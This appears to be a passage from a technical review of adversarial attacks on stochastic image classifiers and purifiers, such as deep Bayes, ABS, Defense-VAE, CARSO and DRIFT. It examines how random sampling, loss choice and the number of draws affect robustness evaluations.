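The reconstruction term is high when the code makes the image likely, and the label term is high when the code makes the candidate label likely. The prior term, log p(z), is higher for codes that are typical under the standard normal distribution. Subtracting the posterior term, log q(z | x, y), corrects for the encoder sampling some codes more often than others. Together the four terms estimate the joint log-probability of the image and the label. With ten classes, every prediction uses 100 codes.

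Suppose the classifier draws only two codes per class. The codes for "3" score −100 and −104, and the codes for "8" score −103 and −101. The logits are about −100.7 and −101.6, so the predicted label is "3", with a probability of 0.71. On another run, the second code for "8" might score −98 instead, which raises the logit for "8" to −98.7 and lowers the probability of "3" to 0.12. A single high-scoring code can decide the label because the scores pass through an exponential.

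The purely generative versions did badly on natural images, and two of them stayed below 50% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues therefore gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers features from an intermediate layer of VGG16, an ordinary trained network, instead of pixels. This raised clean accuracy to around 90% but put an undefended discriminative network at the front of the classifier.

Some of their detectors reject images with a low probability under the generative model. Another compares the classifier's output probabilities for an image with the average output for clean training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is too large. They set each threshold so that the detector would wrongly reject 5% of clean training images.

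### The results of 2018

Li and colleagues attacked their MNIST models with 40 steps of size 0.01, using both PGD and the momentum method. The table compares three generative models with two others. GBY is like GBZ except that the label determines the distribution of codes. In GFZ, the image decoder takes both the label and the code as input. DBX is a discriminative model that predicts the label from a sampled code, much as VIB does. The other is a Bayesian neural network, which switches off units at random.

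| Model | PGD, ε = 0.2 | Momentum, ε = 0.2 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Momentum, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 57.4% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 5.6% |
| GBY | 35.9% | 22.9% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| GFZ | 37.7% | 40.4% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| DBX | 18.3% | 28.7% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| Bayesian network | 12.0% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The momentum attack reduces GBZ's accuracy to 5.6% at ε = 0.3, although GBZ looks far more robust than the other models under PGD with the same number and size of steps. Taking the lower of the two accuracies for each model at that budget, GBZ is slightly below the discriminative DBX, which has 6.0%. At ε = 0.2 the generative models still lead, with 22.9% to 37.7% against 18.3% for DBX.

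Momentum may have hurt GBZ so much because its running total combines gradients from many steps, each with new random codes, which averages out some of the sampling noise. However, momentum weakened the attack on DBX, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, PGD left VGG16 with 0.6% accuracy and GBZ on VGG16 features with 38.3%. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, their accuracies were 0.0% and 24.2%. The momentum attack left GBZ with 29.1% accuracy at ε = 0.05, 24.1% at 0.1 and 22.6% at 0.2. Accuracy changed little at the larger budgets, which suggests that the attack was weak.

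Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking with attacks that do not differentiate through the model. One of these, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the output scores for slightly different images. On 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, GBZ kept 79.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD. Because PGD, which uses the exact gradient, lowered accuracy more, they judged masking unlikely. The comparison is weak evidence when the model samples, because the scores for two nearby images then differ partly by chance. This noise also degrades SPSA's estimates, so PGD can beat SPSA and still be much weaker than the best attack.

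The appendix of the same paper includes a better test, in which the attacker knows that the model samples codes. The attacker computes a separate prediction from each set of codes and lowers the sum of the log-probabilities for the true label. At ε = 0.2, this attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 57.4% to 35.5% for GBZ and from 35.9% to 22.0% for GBY. The detector based on the joint probability of image and label caught 90.7% of the successful attacks on GBZ.

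Li and colleagues then penalized the attack for being detected. With a moderate penalty, GBZ's accuracy was 71.2% and the detector caught only 22.4% of the successful attacks. They concluded that the attack could not break the classifier and the detector together, because doing better against one meant doing worse against the other. But by these figures, it got past both on about 22% of the digits (28.8% × 77.6%). This attack did face a trade-off, but that does not show that every attack must.

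### How the 2020 attack took shape

Tramèr and colleagues chose GBZ as one of their thirteen test cases because it is complex, with three networks, four scoring terms, heavy random sampling and a detector. They suspected that some of the four terms mattered more than others, and that an attack on the classifier would need only small changes to fool the detector too. They also noticed that accuracy in the original tests stayed above zero even at ε = 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. They ran their own tests on the released models, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

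Running PGD for more steps and with more latent codes did little to lower accuracy. A much cruder attack added random noise to each image and repeated this with fresh noise. After a few thousand attempts, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%.

The noise was not responsible. When Tramèr and colleagues classified the same clean test digit repeatedly, the model gave a wrong label in roughly 5% to 10% of runs. An attacker could therefore resubmit an unaltered image until the model made a mistake. Ten codes per class were too few to give a stable label because the scores varied too much from one draw to the next. Using more codes would fix this, but every prediction would require more computation.

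Because of this discovery, Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that the model would misclassify on most draws. They compared the four terms across the classes and found that only the label term mattered, because the others were nearly the same for every candidate label.

GBZ's structure helps explain this. Its image decoder never receives the label, and it has to reconstruct the same picture from the codes for "3" and from the codes for "8". If it does so equally well from both, the reconstruction term adds the same amount to both logits and the softmax cancels it. The term meant to test whether a class could have produced the image therefore had almost no effect on the prediction. In practice, the label came mainly from a network that took a sampled code as input, as in the discriminative models of 2016.

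Tramèr and colleagues therefore ran PGD to raise the label term's cross-entropy for the true class and ignored the other three terms. They computed this cross-entropy with 100 latent codes per class instead of ten, which is essentially EOT, and tested the resulting images on the original model, which uses ten codes. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets.

### Getting past the detector

The detector based on Kullback–Leibler divergence caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although they were not designed to evade it. To evade it completely, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the divergence directly. This required optimising the scores of all classes at once, and was slow and unsuccessful.

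They then switched to a feature adversary, an attacked image whose internal representation matches that of a clean image from another class. If an attacked frog image produces the same internal values as a clean truck image, every later calculation gives the same result for both, including the one that decides whether to reject the image. Matching the label decoder's outputs in this way beat the classifier and detector together on 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

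An even simpler version worked on every CIFAR-10 image. Let Φ(x) be the VGG16 features of an image and x_t a clean image of another class. The attack looks for an image x′ within the budget that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖².

This loss contains no random numbers, because VGG16 computes its features before the model samples any codes. The attacker needs no averaging and can ignore the encoder, the decoders and the detector. Li and colleagues had warned that an attacker might find an image with little visible distortion whose features are close to those of the wrong class.

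The MNIST model has no VGG16 stage to exploit. Each attacked image fooled its classifier and detector with a probability of about 90%. The attack's remaining failures may be unavoidable, since the model also fails on clean digits about 10% of the time. Even if the model processed an attacked 3 exactly as it would a clean 8, it would not label the image "8" on every run.

To check this explanation, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed, which did not change the model's accuracy. They then ran PGD on the label term, stopping as soon as an image also fooled the detector, and the attack succeeded on every digit. This 100% success rate applies only to known random draws, so the rate against a model that draws new samples each time is still 90%. They left open whether better MNIST attacks could succeed on nearly every draw.

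### What averaging solved and what needed a better loss

Averaging over codes dealt with the variation between draws. Images fitted to ten codes could fail on the next ten, while images fitted to 100 usually worked on new ones. But using more codes had not been enough for Tramèr and colleagues, who had already tried it before they changed the loss.

The formula for the logit suggests one reason. The gradient of log((1/S) Σ exp(scoreᵢ)), where S is the number of codes, is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate codes:

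Σ wᵢ × ∇scoreᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

Two codes that score −100 and −104 have weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If the scores of 100 codes are this far apart, a few of them determine almost the entire gradient, and the noise falls by much less than the usual factor of ten. Averaging the label term directly gives every code the same weight.

The reconstruction term also adds noise to the gradient. Its average effect on the difference between two logits may be close to zero, but each class draws its own codes, so the random errors do not cancel. Suppose that at one pixel the useful gradient from the label term is 0.2, and that the reconstruction terms of the two classes each add noise with a standard deviation of 1. The combined noise then has a standard deviation of 1.4, and a single draw gives the right sign only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 draws with equal weights raises this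 to 92%. Dropping the reconstruction term removes the noise without extra computation.

The difference between the two remedies is clearer in another defence that the same study examined, a detector proposed by Roth and colleagues. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for a clean image. Roth and colleagues' own attack with PGD and EOT had a low success rate, and they claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, which the detector flags. EOT made the images more stable under noise but did not reduce the excessive confidence.

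Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's logits match those of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and a detector with one source of noise caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also used EOT to average the new loss over the noise, the detector caught none.

### Analysis by synthesis

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) proposed analysis by synthesis (ABS), a generative classifier that avoids two weaknesses of GBZ. ABS has a separate VAE for each digit, so the reconstruction depends on the class. It uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool.

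To classify an image, ABS searches each VAE's latent space for the code that best fits the image. In each one, it tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for unusual codes, and ABS picks the class with the highest score. A small constant added to each class's score makes the probabilities more equal when no class fits the image. For ten digits, ABS tries 80,000 random codes per image, compared with 100 for deep Bayes.

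The search also prevents an attacker from computing the gradient in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, and tested the model with attacks that estimate the gradient numerically, attacks that use only the predicted label, adversarial images made on other models, and a new attack designed for ABS. The new attack moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong class. For each image they kept the most successful attack. A variant, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white.

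| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | Median l-infinity change needed | l2 budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 | 3% |
| PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 | 35% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 0.23 | 80% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 0.44 | 39% |

ABS was by far the most robust model under the l2 budget, but it kept only 8% accuracy at the standard l-infinity budget. On its own, the basic iterative method with estimated gradients reduced ABS's accuracy to 13%. Binary ABS kept 77%, but rounding alone gave an ordinary network 64%, so the generative model explains at most a modest part of that result. Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would beat the PGD-trained network at a slightly larger budget of 0.35, because the PGD-trained network is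 fitted to 0.3.

They also derived a lower bound on the l2 change an attacker needs. Each class score contains the squared distance between the image and its best reconstruction, and a small change to the image can change this distance only slightly. For ABS, the bound averages 0.69 per digit. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.025 exceeds this, so the bound does not rule out an attack at ε = 0.3. The bound also assumes that the search finds the best code for each class, but the search can only approximate it.

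Many of the images that fooled ABS looked to people like something between two digits. This supports the generative argument better than the accuracy at ε = 0.3 does, because it suggests that the attacker often had to change what the image showed.

Later work added little to these tests. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) ran no new attacks on ABS and Binary ABS, but copied the original figures and described them as upper bounds on robustness. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) judged that plain ABS has very low l-infinity robustness and noted that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images. Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to test whether their attacks on deep Bayes also work on ABS. ABS has also been hard to extend, reaching only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment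 by Schott and colleagues.

### Generative classifiers since 2025

Better image generators have revived interest in generative classifiers. A diffusion model can classify an image by adding random noise to it, removing the noise once for each candidate class, and choosing the class with the smallest average error. Like deep Bayes, it compares noisy scores across classes, so an attacker again has to choose how many draws to average and which loss to use. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) proposes a generative classifier built from VAR, another kind of image generator.

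*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers beat discriminative ones on all five datasets used to test distribution shift, where test images differ systematically from training images. The result supports the idea that modelling whole images discourages reliance on superficial cues. It provides little evidence about iterated attacks, because a distribution shift isn't chosen pixel by pixel to fool a particular model. The superficial cues may also differ from the patterns that such an attack exploits.

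Other researchers use diffusion models without making them compare the classes. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training in the fine-tuning stage. As with the CIFAR-10 version of deep Bayes, an attacker can try to match the features of another class. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to supply extra images and guide a classifier's internal features during adversarial training. Combining these two uses consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main test was AutoAttack, and the finished classifier doesn't need to run the diffusion model.

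## Autoencoders that clean the image before classification, 2018–2026

A purifier cleans the image and leaves the labeling to a separate classifier, whereas a generative classifier chooses the label itself. With a VAE as the purifier, the encoder takes the attacked image x, the decoder turns a sampled code into a cleaner image x\*, and the classifier receives only x\*. Designers hope that the short code will not preserve the attacker's faint pattern. Luo and Pfister's purifier for MNIST, for example, compresses 784 pixel values into a code of 256 numbers.

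### Why an attack on the classifier alone is not a test

The loss of the whole system depends on the original pixels only through the cleaned image. The chain rule therefore gives

∂loss/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂loss/∂x\*ⱼ) × (∂x\*ⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The left factor is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and the right factor describes how each cleaned pixel changes with each original pixel. An attacker who differentiates only the classifier omits the right factor and computes the left one at the uncleaned image.

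Suppose an image has two pixels, the purifier replaces both with their average, and the classifier's loss is 3x\*₁ − x\*₂, where x\*₁ and x\*₂ are the cleaned pixels. The classifier's gradient is (3, −1), so an attack on the classifier raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. The average stays the same, so the purifier erases the attack. The gradient of the whole system is (1, 1), since each original pixel contributes half of both cleaned pixels. Raising both pixels by ε passes through the purifier unchanged and raises the loss by 2ε. Without a purifier, the best attack would raise the loss by 4ε. The purifier therefore halves the damage, but a test that computed the attack from the classifier's gradient alone would suggest that it removed all of it.

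A VAE has a similar effect on a larger scale. For a fixed draw, a code of 256 numbers can respond to at most 256 independent directions of small change, so at least 528 of the 784 directions have no first-order effect on the reconstruction. An attack computed on the classifier alone wastes part of its budget on those directions, which an attack on the whole system avoids.

Before 2018, Gu and Rigazio studied autoencoders that remove perturbations. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) summarises their finding that placing such an autoencoder in front of a classifier can make the system more vulnerable when the attack targets both.

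### Two purifiers from 2018

Luo and Pfister thought of classification under attack as a two-player game. An attacker can optimise against a defender who always makes the same move, so they chose a VAE, which samples randomly. Their experiments did not test the VAE against an attacker who optimises against it, because their attacker did not know it was there.

On MNIST, with ε up to 0.12, accuracy under the strongest reported FGSM attack was 40.8% without a defence, 84.5% with the VAE, and 50.5% with JPEG compression at quality 23, which discards fine detail. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of roughly 8/255, accuracy was 12.4% without a defence, 52.1% with the VAE, and 48.3% with JPEG compression.

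Luo and Pfister trained VAEs on random patches 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide because training on whole photographs of 299 × 299 pixels would have taken too long. To clean a photograph, their program cuts it into patches, reconstructs each one, puts them back and averages any overlaps. A smoothing filter then hides the seams. The filter alone raised accuracy by roughly 10% on both clean and attacked images. The method handles images of any size without retraining. However, the training patches came from the same 1,000 photographs used for testing, which may have improved the results.

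They measured the attack by the l2 length of the change divided by the l2 length of the image. Under iterated FGSM with ten steps, accuracy was:

| Relative l2 change | No defence | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | VAE, 64-pixel patches | Average of four VAE reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 15.0% | 85.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% |
| 0.043 | 2.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
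| 0.074 | 2.0% | 52.6% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

At the largest change, the VAE performed about as well as crude JPEG compression, which offers no real protection once the attacker takes it into account. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested JPEG at quality 50 in front of four ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255. Accuracy was between 19% and 41% under PGD attacks that ignored the compression, and 0% on all four networks under attacks that allowed for it. The 2018 results give no reason to expect the patchwise VAE to do better than JPEG under such an attack, though it might.

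Li and Ji trained Defense-VAE to turn attacked images into clean ones. They compared it with Defense-GAN, a purifier that searches a generative model for the picture closest to the input. Defense-GAN typically takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts, while Defense-VAE needs one pass through its encoder and decoder. Li and Ji measured it as about 50 times faster. They also tried retraining the classifier on reconstructed images, and fine-tuning the VAE and classifier together. The averages over four classifiers and three attacks were:

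| System | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no attack | 98.05% | 85.05% |
| Classifier alone, attacked | 7.56% | 10.34% |
| Defense-VAE | 94.90% | 79.24% |
| Defense-VAE, retrained classifier | 96.13% | 84.50% |
| Defense-VAE, trained together | 97.61% | 86.31% |
| Defense-GAN | 97.39% | 82.55% |

The attacks were FGSM, FGSM after a small random step, and Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. None was an iterated signed attack. Both FGSM attacks used ε = 0.3, and the VAE had trained on examples of all three attacks, including FGSM examples at that ε.

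On Fashion-MNIST, the jointly trained system was more accurate on attacked images than the original classifier was on clean ones. The extra training may explain this. Label leaking may also have contributed, since the purifier had trained on FGSM images.

Joint training also shows that an attack on the whole system was feasible. To train the two networks together, Li and Ji backpropagated the classification loss through the decoder and the sampled code to the encoder's weights. An attacker can continue the same backward pass to the pixels to get the gradient of the whole system. Li and Ji describe no such attack in their account of the white-box tests, so the high accuracies apply to an attacker who ignores the purifier.

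### CARSO: a purifier that reads the classifier's activations

The 2018 purifiers were placed in front of classifiers with no robustness of their own, whereas CARSO (Counter-Adversarial Recall of Synthetic Observations) starts with an adversarially trained classifier. Its purifier reads the classifier's activations, the values computed internally while processing the image, rather than the image itself. The rationale is that a small change to the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, so the activations should describe an attack more fully than the pixels do.

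The purifier is a conditional VAE, a VAE whose decoder receives extra information along with the random code. On CIFAR-10, CARSO classifies an image in six steps:

1. The classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, processes the image, and the program records the activations of 26 layers.
2. Small networks compress these activations into 512 numbers.
3. A random number generator supplies a code of 128 independent standard normal draws.
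4. The decoder combines the code with the 512 numbers and produces a cleaned image.
5. The program repeats the draw and the decoding until it has eight cleaned images.
6. The same classifier processes all eight, and a formula combines its logits into one prediction.

The designers kept the classifier fixed and trained the purifier on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with FGSM and PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. They trained it to output the clean version of each image. The encoder that reads the image is needed only during this training.

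At test time the latent code is drawn from the standard normal distribution, so it does not depend on the image. The gradient instead runs from the prediction back through the classifier, the decoder and the recorded activations to the pixels. Every part of this path is differentiable, which is partly why the designers preferred a VAE to a diffusion model, although the VAE's poorer reconstructions reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

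They attacked the complete system with AutoAttack's version for random models, using 100 steps and K = 20 draws per step. Each run of CARSO already decodes S = 8 images, so a single attack step involves 160 cleaned images. The results at 8/255 were:

| Images | Classifier alone, clean | CARSO, clean | Classifier alone, attacked | CARSO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
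| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

On CIFAR-10, CARSO lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 8.4 points under attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.13%, higher than the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. Under a separate PGD attack with 200 steps and K = 20, its accuracy was 76.89%.

The CIFAR-100 result is harder to believe. The attack reduced CARSO's accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it reduced the accuracy of the classifier inside CARSO by almost 35 points. Either the purifier removes nearly every perturbation, or the attack could not easily find a useful direction.

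### The formula that combines eight predictions

Let lᵢₛ be the logit for class i on cleaned image s. CARSO computes the probability of class i as

Pᵢ = (1/Z) × Πₛ exp(exp(lᵢₛ)),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of Pᵢ is Σₛ exp(lᵢₛ) − log Z, so CARSO picks the class with the largest sum of exponentiated logits.

CARSO's formula for combining logits is meant to stop an attacker from changing the label by manipulating only a few of the cleaned images. Suppose there are three cleaned images, each with a logit of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". If the attacker pushes the cat logit on one image down to −20, the average cat logit falls to −3.3, and logit averaging picks "dog". CARSO instead sums the exponentials of the logits, which gives 297 for "cat" and 22 for "dog", so it still picks "cat".

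Raising a wrong logit has the opposite result. If the attacker leaves the cat logits at 5 and raises the dog logit on one image to 7, CARSO's sums are 445 for "cat" and 1,111 for "dog". One manipulated image out of three decides the label, while averaging the logits or the probabilities would still give "cat". Dividing by Z cannot change which class has the highest probability, because Z is the same for every class, though the designers argue that it limits this kind of attack.

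In the same tests with ordinary averaging, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 86.9%, but accuracy under attack was 0.86% with averaged logits and 0.92% with averaged probabilities. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was about 4.4% with either kind of averaging. The designers took the contrast as strong support for their formula.

It may instead show that the formula weakens the attack. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 on all eight cleaned images and each of the nine other classes has a logit of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives the true class 69%. Under CARSO's formula, the true class's sum is 415 higher than each of the others, so each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes on every draw. AutoAttack's other loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids the rounding only if it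 is computed from the sums rather than the finished probabilities.

To separate the two explanations, a tester could make adversarial images against the version with averaged probabilities and give the same images to the version with CARSO's formula. If all eight cleaned images clearly show the same wrong class, every rule will choose it. The CARSO paper does not report this test.

It does report a check at ε = 0.95, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 4.7%. That result shows little about accuracy at ε = 8/255, because a random starting point alone can wipe out most of the image at the larger budget.

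The adversarially trained classifier kept 67.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 on its own, but less than 1% with the purifier and ordinary averaging of probabilities. The purifier appears to have introduced a new vulnerability, much as Gu and Rigazio had warned. Small changes to the activations can plausibly make the decoder produce an image of an object from another class, which would explain the drop.

All of these figures come from CARSO's designers. RobustBench cannot provide an independent test because its rules exclude models that sample at test time. Until someone tests CARSO with a loss that avoids the rounding, 76.13% is best read as an upper limit on its robust accuracy, which could be far lower.

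### Sample counts and exact gradients

When the loss gives a usable gradient, the attacker must still decide how many draws to average. Diffusion purifiers show why this is a separate question from whether the gradient is exact. They remove noise in many small steps, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate values of each one. Guesmi and Shafique could not run one of their adaptive attacks on DiffPure, a 2022 diffusion purifier, because the full gradients needed too much memory. Their comparison therefore tested DiffPure less thoroughly than their own defence.

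Testers often use approximate gradients to save memory. Lin and colleagues first reported 78.12% accuracy at 8/255 for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10. Their test used the version of AutoAttack meant for deterministic models, with gradients from the adjoint method, which saves memory by retracing the purifier's steps backwards. When they later repeated the test using PGD with 20 draws per step, accuracy fell to 66.41%, according to *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Both the attack and the number of draws changed, so the drop of nearly 12 points cannot be attributed to either alone.

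Averaging more draws reduces random error in the gradient but not consistent error. If every approximate gradient is wrong in the same direction, the average of a thousand will be too. Liu and colleagues compared one draw with ten and changed only K, so their comparison measures the effect of random error more cleanly. Computing the exact gradient of a VAE purifier takes little computation, so a tester can use the savings for more draws.

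### From five draws to twenty

Guesmi and Shafique provide the clearest measurements of how K affects an attack. Their defence, DRIFT, places four small convolutional filters, rather than a VAE, in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. The filters are fully differentiable, so the attacker again has exact gradients.

The designers trained the filters to give gradients that point in different directions. For two filters with input gradients g₁ and g₂, they define gradient consensus as

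(g₁·g₂)² / (‖g₁‖₂² × ‖g₂‖₂²),

the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It equals 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Low consensus means that a step that harms the system under one filter may do little under another. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier based on the transformer design, PGD images made for one filter left the system with 71% to 77% accuracy when it used a different filter.

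In their tests, separating the gradients greatly improved accuracy when the attack included the filters. Filters trained without the separation terms kept 76.12% accuracy on ViT-B/16 at 4/255 when the attacker ignored them, but only 8.47% when the attack included them with K = 5. With the separation terms, the figures were 74.66% and 56.74%. The two sets of filters would have looked about equally good under the kind of test that Luo and Pfister used in 2018.

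The main experiments used K = 5, but an appendix gives results for up to 20 draws on ViT-B/16:

| ε | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Drop from K = 5 to K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 5.82 points |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 13.76 points |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 19.05 points |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 19.04 points |

Increasing the number of draws per step from five to 20 cut the measured accuracy by a third at an epsilon of 4/255 and by half at 8/255. The attack with 20 draws also used four times as many gradients, so taking more steps with five draws each might have produced some of the same drop.

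Accuracy was still falling at K = 20. At 8/255, the first doubling of K lowered accuracy by 12.70 points and the second lowered it by 6.34. If the drop kept halving with each further doubling, accuracy would settle at about 12%. This is a rough extrapolation from three points, but it shows that even 20 draws can overstate robustness.

An attacker can compute DRIFT's average gradient exactly, without sampling, because the model picks from only four filters. Running all four takes four backward passes, one fewer than the main test used. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. The chance rises to 78% with ten draws and 99% with 20, though some filters will usually still be drawn more often and so have more weight in the average. Guesmi and Shafique report only sampled averages. A VAE has infinitely many possible codes, so an attacker cannot run them all.

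Guesmi and Shafique also looked for signs of gradient masking. They found that the gradients had ordinary sizes and agreed with slopes measured by changing the image slightly and recomputing the loss. Both calculations used the same random filters, so the check confirms that each gradient is correct for its draws but does not test whether five draws represent the whole model.

Guesmi and Shafique also attacked DRIFT with BPDA, which approximates the gradient by replacing the filters with the identity function in the backward pass. On ViT-B/16, BPDA was weaker than the attack that used the exact gradients, leaving 64.17% accuracy compared with 56.74%.

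### A 2026 claim tested with five draws

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports high robustness for a stochastic classifier that neither cleans its input nor trains on attacked images. The method is called oscillatory predictive learning. The classifier's internal units are vectors that start in random directions and rotate over several steps, influenced by the image and by neighbouring vectors. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict its internal representation of one altered version of an image from another.

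On CIFAR-10 the model had 86.81% clean accuracy. Habibi and colleagues attacked it at 8/255 using PGD with K = 5 and five restarts:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79.80% |
| 20 | 77.90% |
| 50 | 76.51% |
| 100 | 76.10% |

The longest attack used 2,500 gradients per image. It shows that the model's robust accuracy is at most about 76.10%, and that going from 50 to 100 steps with these settings makes little difference. Five draws may still be too few, because the number of draws, K, stayed the same throughout, and an attack limited by noisy gradients can also level off as the number of steps grows.

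DRIFT's 19-point drop may not apply to this model, because the two models may have very different amounts of gradient noise. Habibi and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's version for random models with K = 20, which left accuracy at 76.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five trained models. This similar result makes it less likely that using only five draws caused a large error. But the two tests also used different attacks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of K.

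A transfer attack provides stronger evidence that both tests missed adversarial images. When Habibi and colleagues tested their model on PGD images made with an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. These images lowered accuracy more than images made with the model's own gradients, which is one of the five signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi and colleagues had argued that their model's gradients were informative because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left a higher accuracy of 81.81%. The transfer result suggests otherwise, and they concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

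When each arrow could turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that arrows confined to two dimensions hold one another in place, so an attacker cannot easily move them separately. The two-dimensional version may also give the attacker less useful gradients, and the success of the ResNet-50 images is consistent with that explanation.

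## What protection random sampling can give

An attack on a stochastic model can fail because no image within the budget fools the model on many draws. It can also fail when such images exist but the gradient is too noisy for the attacker to find them. To tell the two cases apart, a tester must decide what counts as fooling a model that gives different answers for the same image.

### Three ways to count a success

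Let q be the share of draws on which the model mislabels a particular attacked image. A tester can classify the image once, take a majority vote over many draws, or submit the image n times and count any error as a success. With a single draw the attack succeeds with probability q, and with n submissions it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If all the errors give the same wrong label, the results are:

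| Errors per draw (q) | One draw | Majority of 101 draws | At least one error in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | about 0% | 64% |
| 30% | 30% | under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 45% | 16% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

If a model mislabels an image in 30% of runs, a majority vote over many runs should still give the correct label. Without voting, an attacker who can submit the image 20 times will almost certainly get a wrong label at least once. The attacker may not need to alter the image, since deep Bayes mislabels clean digits in 5% to 10% of runs.

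The number of submissions also matters when two models have the same average accuracy. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate on a single draw. The fixed one always misclassifies the same tenth of the images, while the random one has a 10% chance of misclassifying any image on each draw. After 20 submissions of each image, the fixed classifier is still right on 90% of the images, but the random one is right all 20 times on only 12% of them. With majority voting over many draws, the random classifier is right on nearly all the images.

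Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the effect of resubmission the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker resubmits the same image and needs to see only the predicted label, not scores or gradients.

Researchers measured the effect of repeated submissions on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. They compared this with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction and so always gives the same answer for the same image. As the number of submissions grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with votes of 100 copies, the size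 used in the original design. This comparison assumes that an attacker can easily make many submissions and needs only one to succeed. A service that blocks users after a few suspicious uploads limits the number of submissions, and therefore most of the advantage an attacker gains by repeating them.

### Averaging steadies the label and the gradient

A defender can reduce the variation by averaging more draws per prediction. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a purifier based on a long random process, defines its classifier as the expected logits over all random outcomes. That expectation is a fixed function of the image, even though each draw is random. The paper argues that a fair test must use enough draws to approximate the expectation closely before anyone declares a success. Attackers and defenders had typically used either one draw or 10 to 30.

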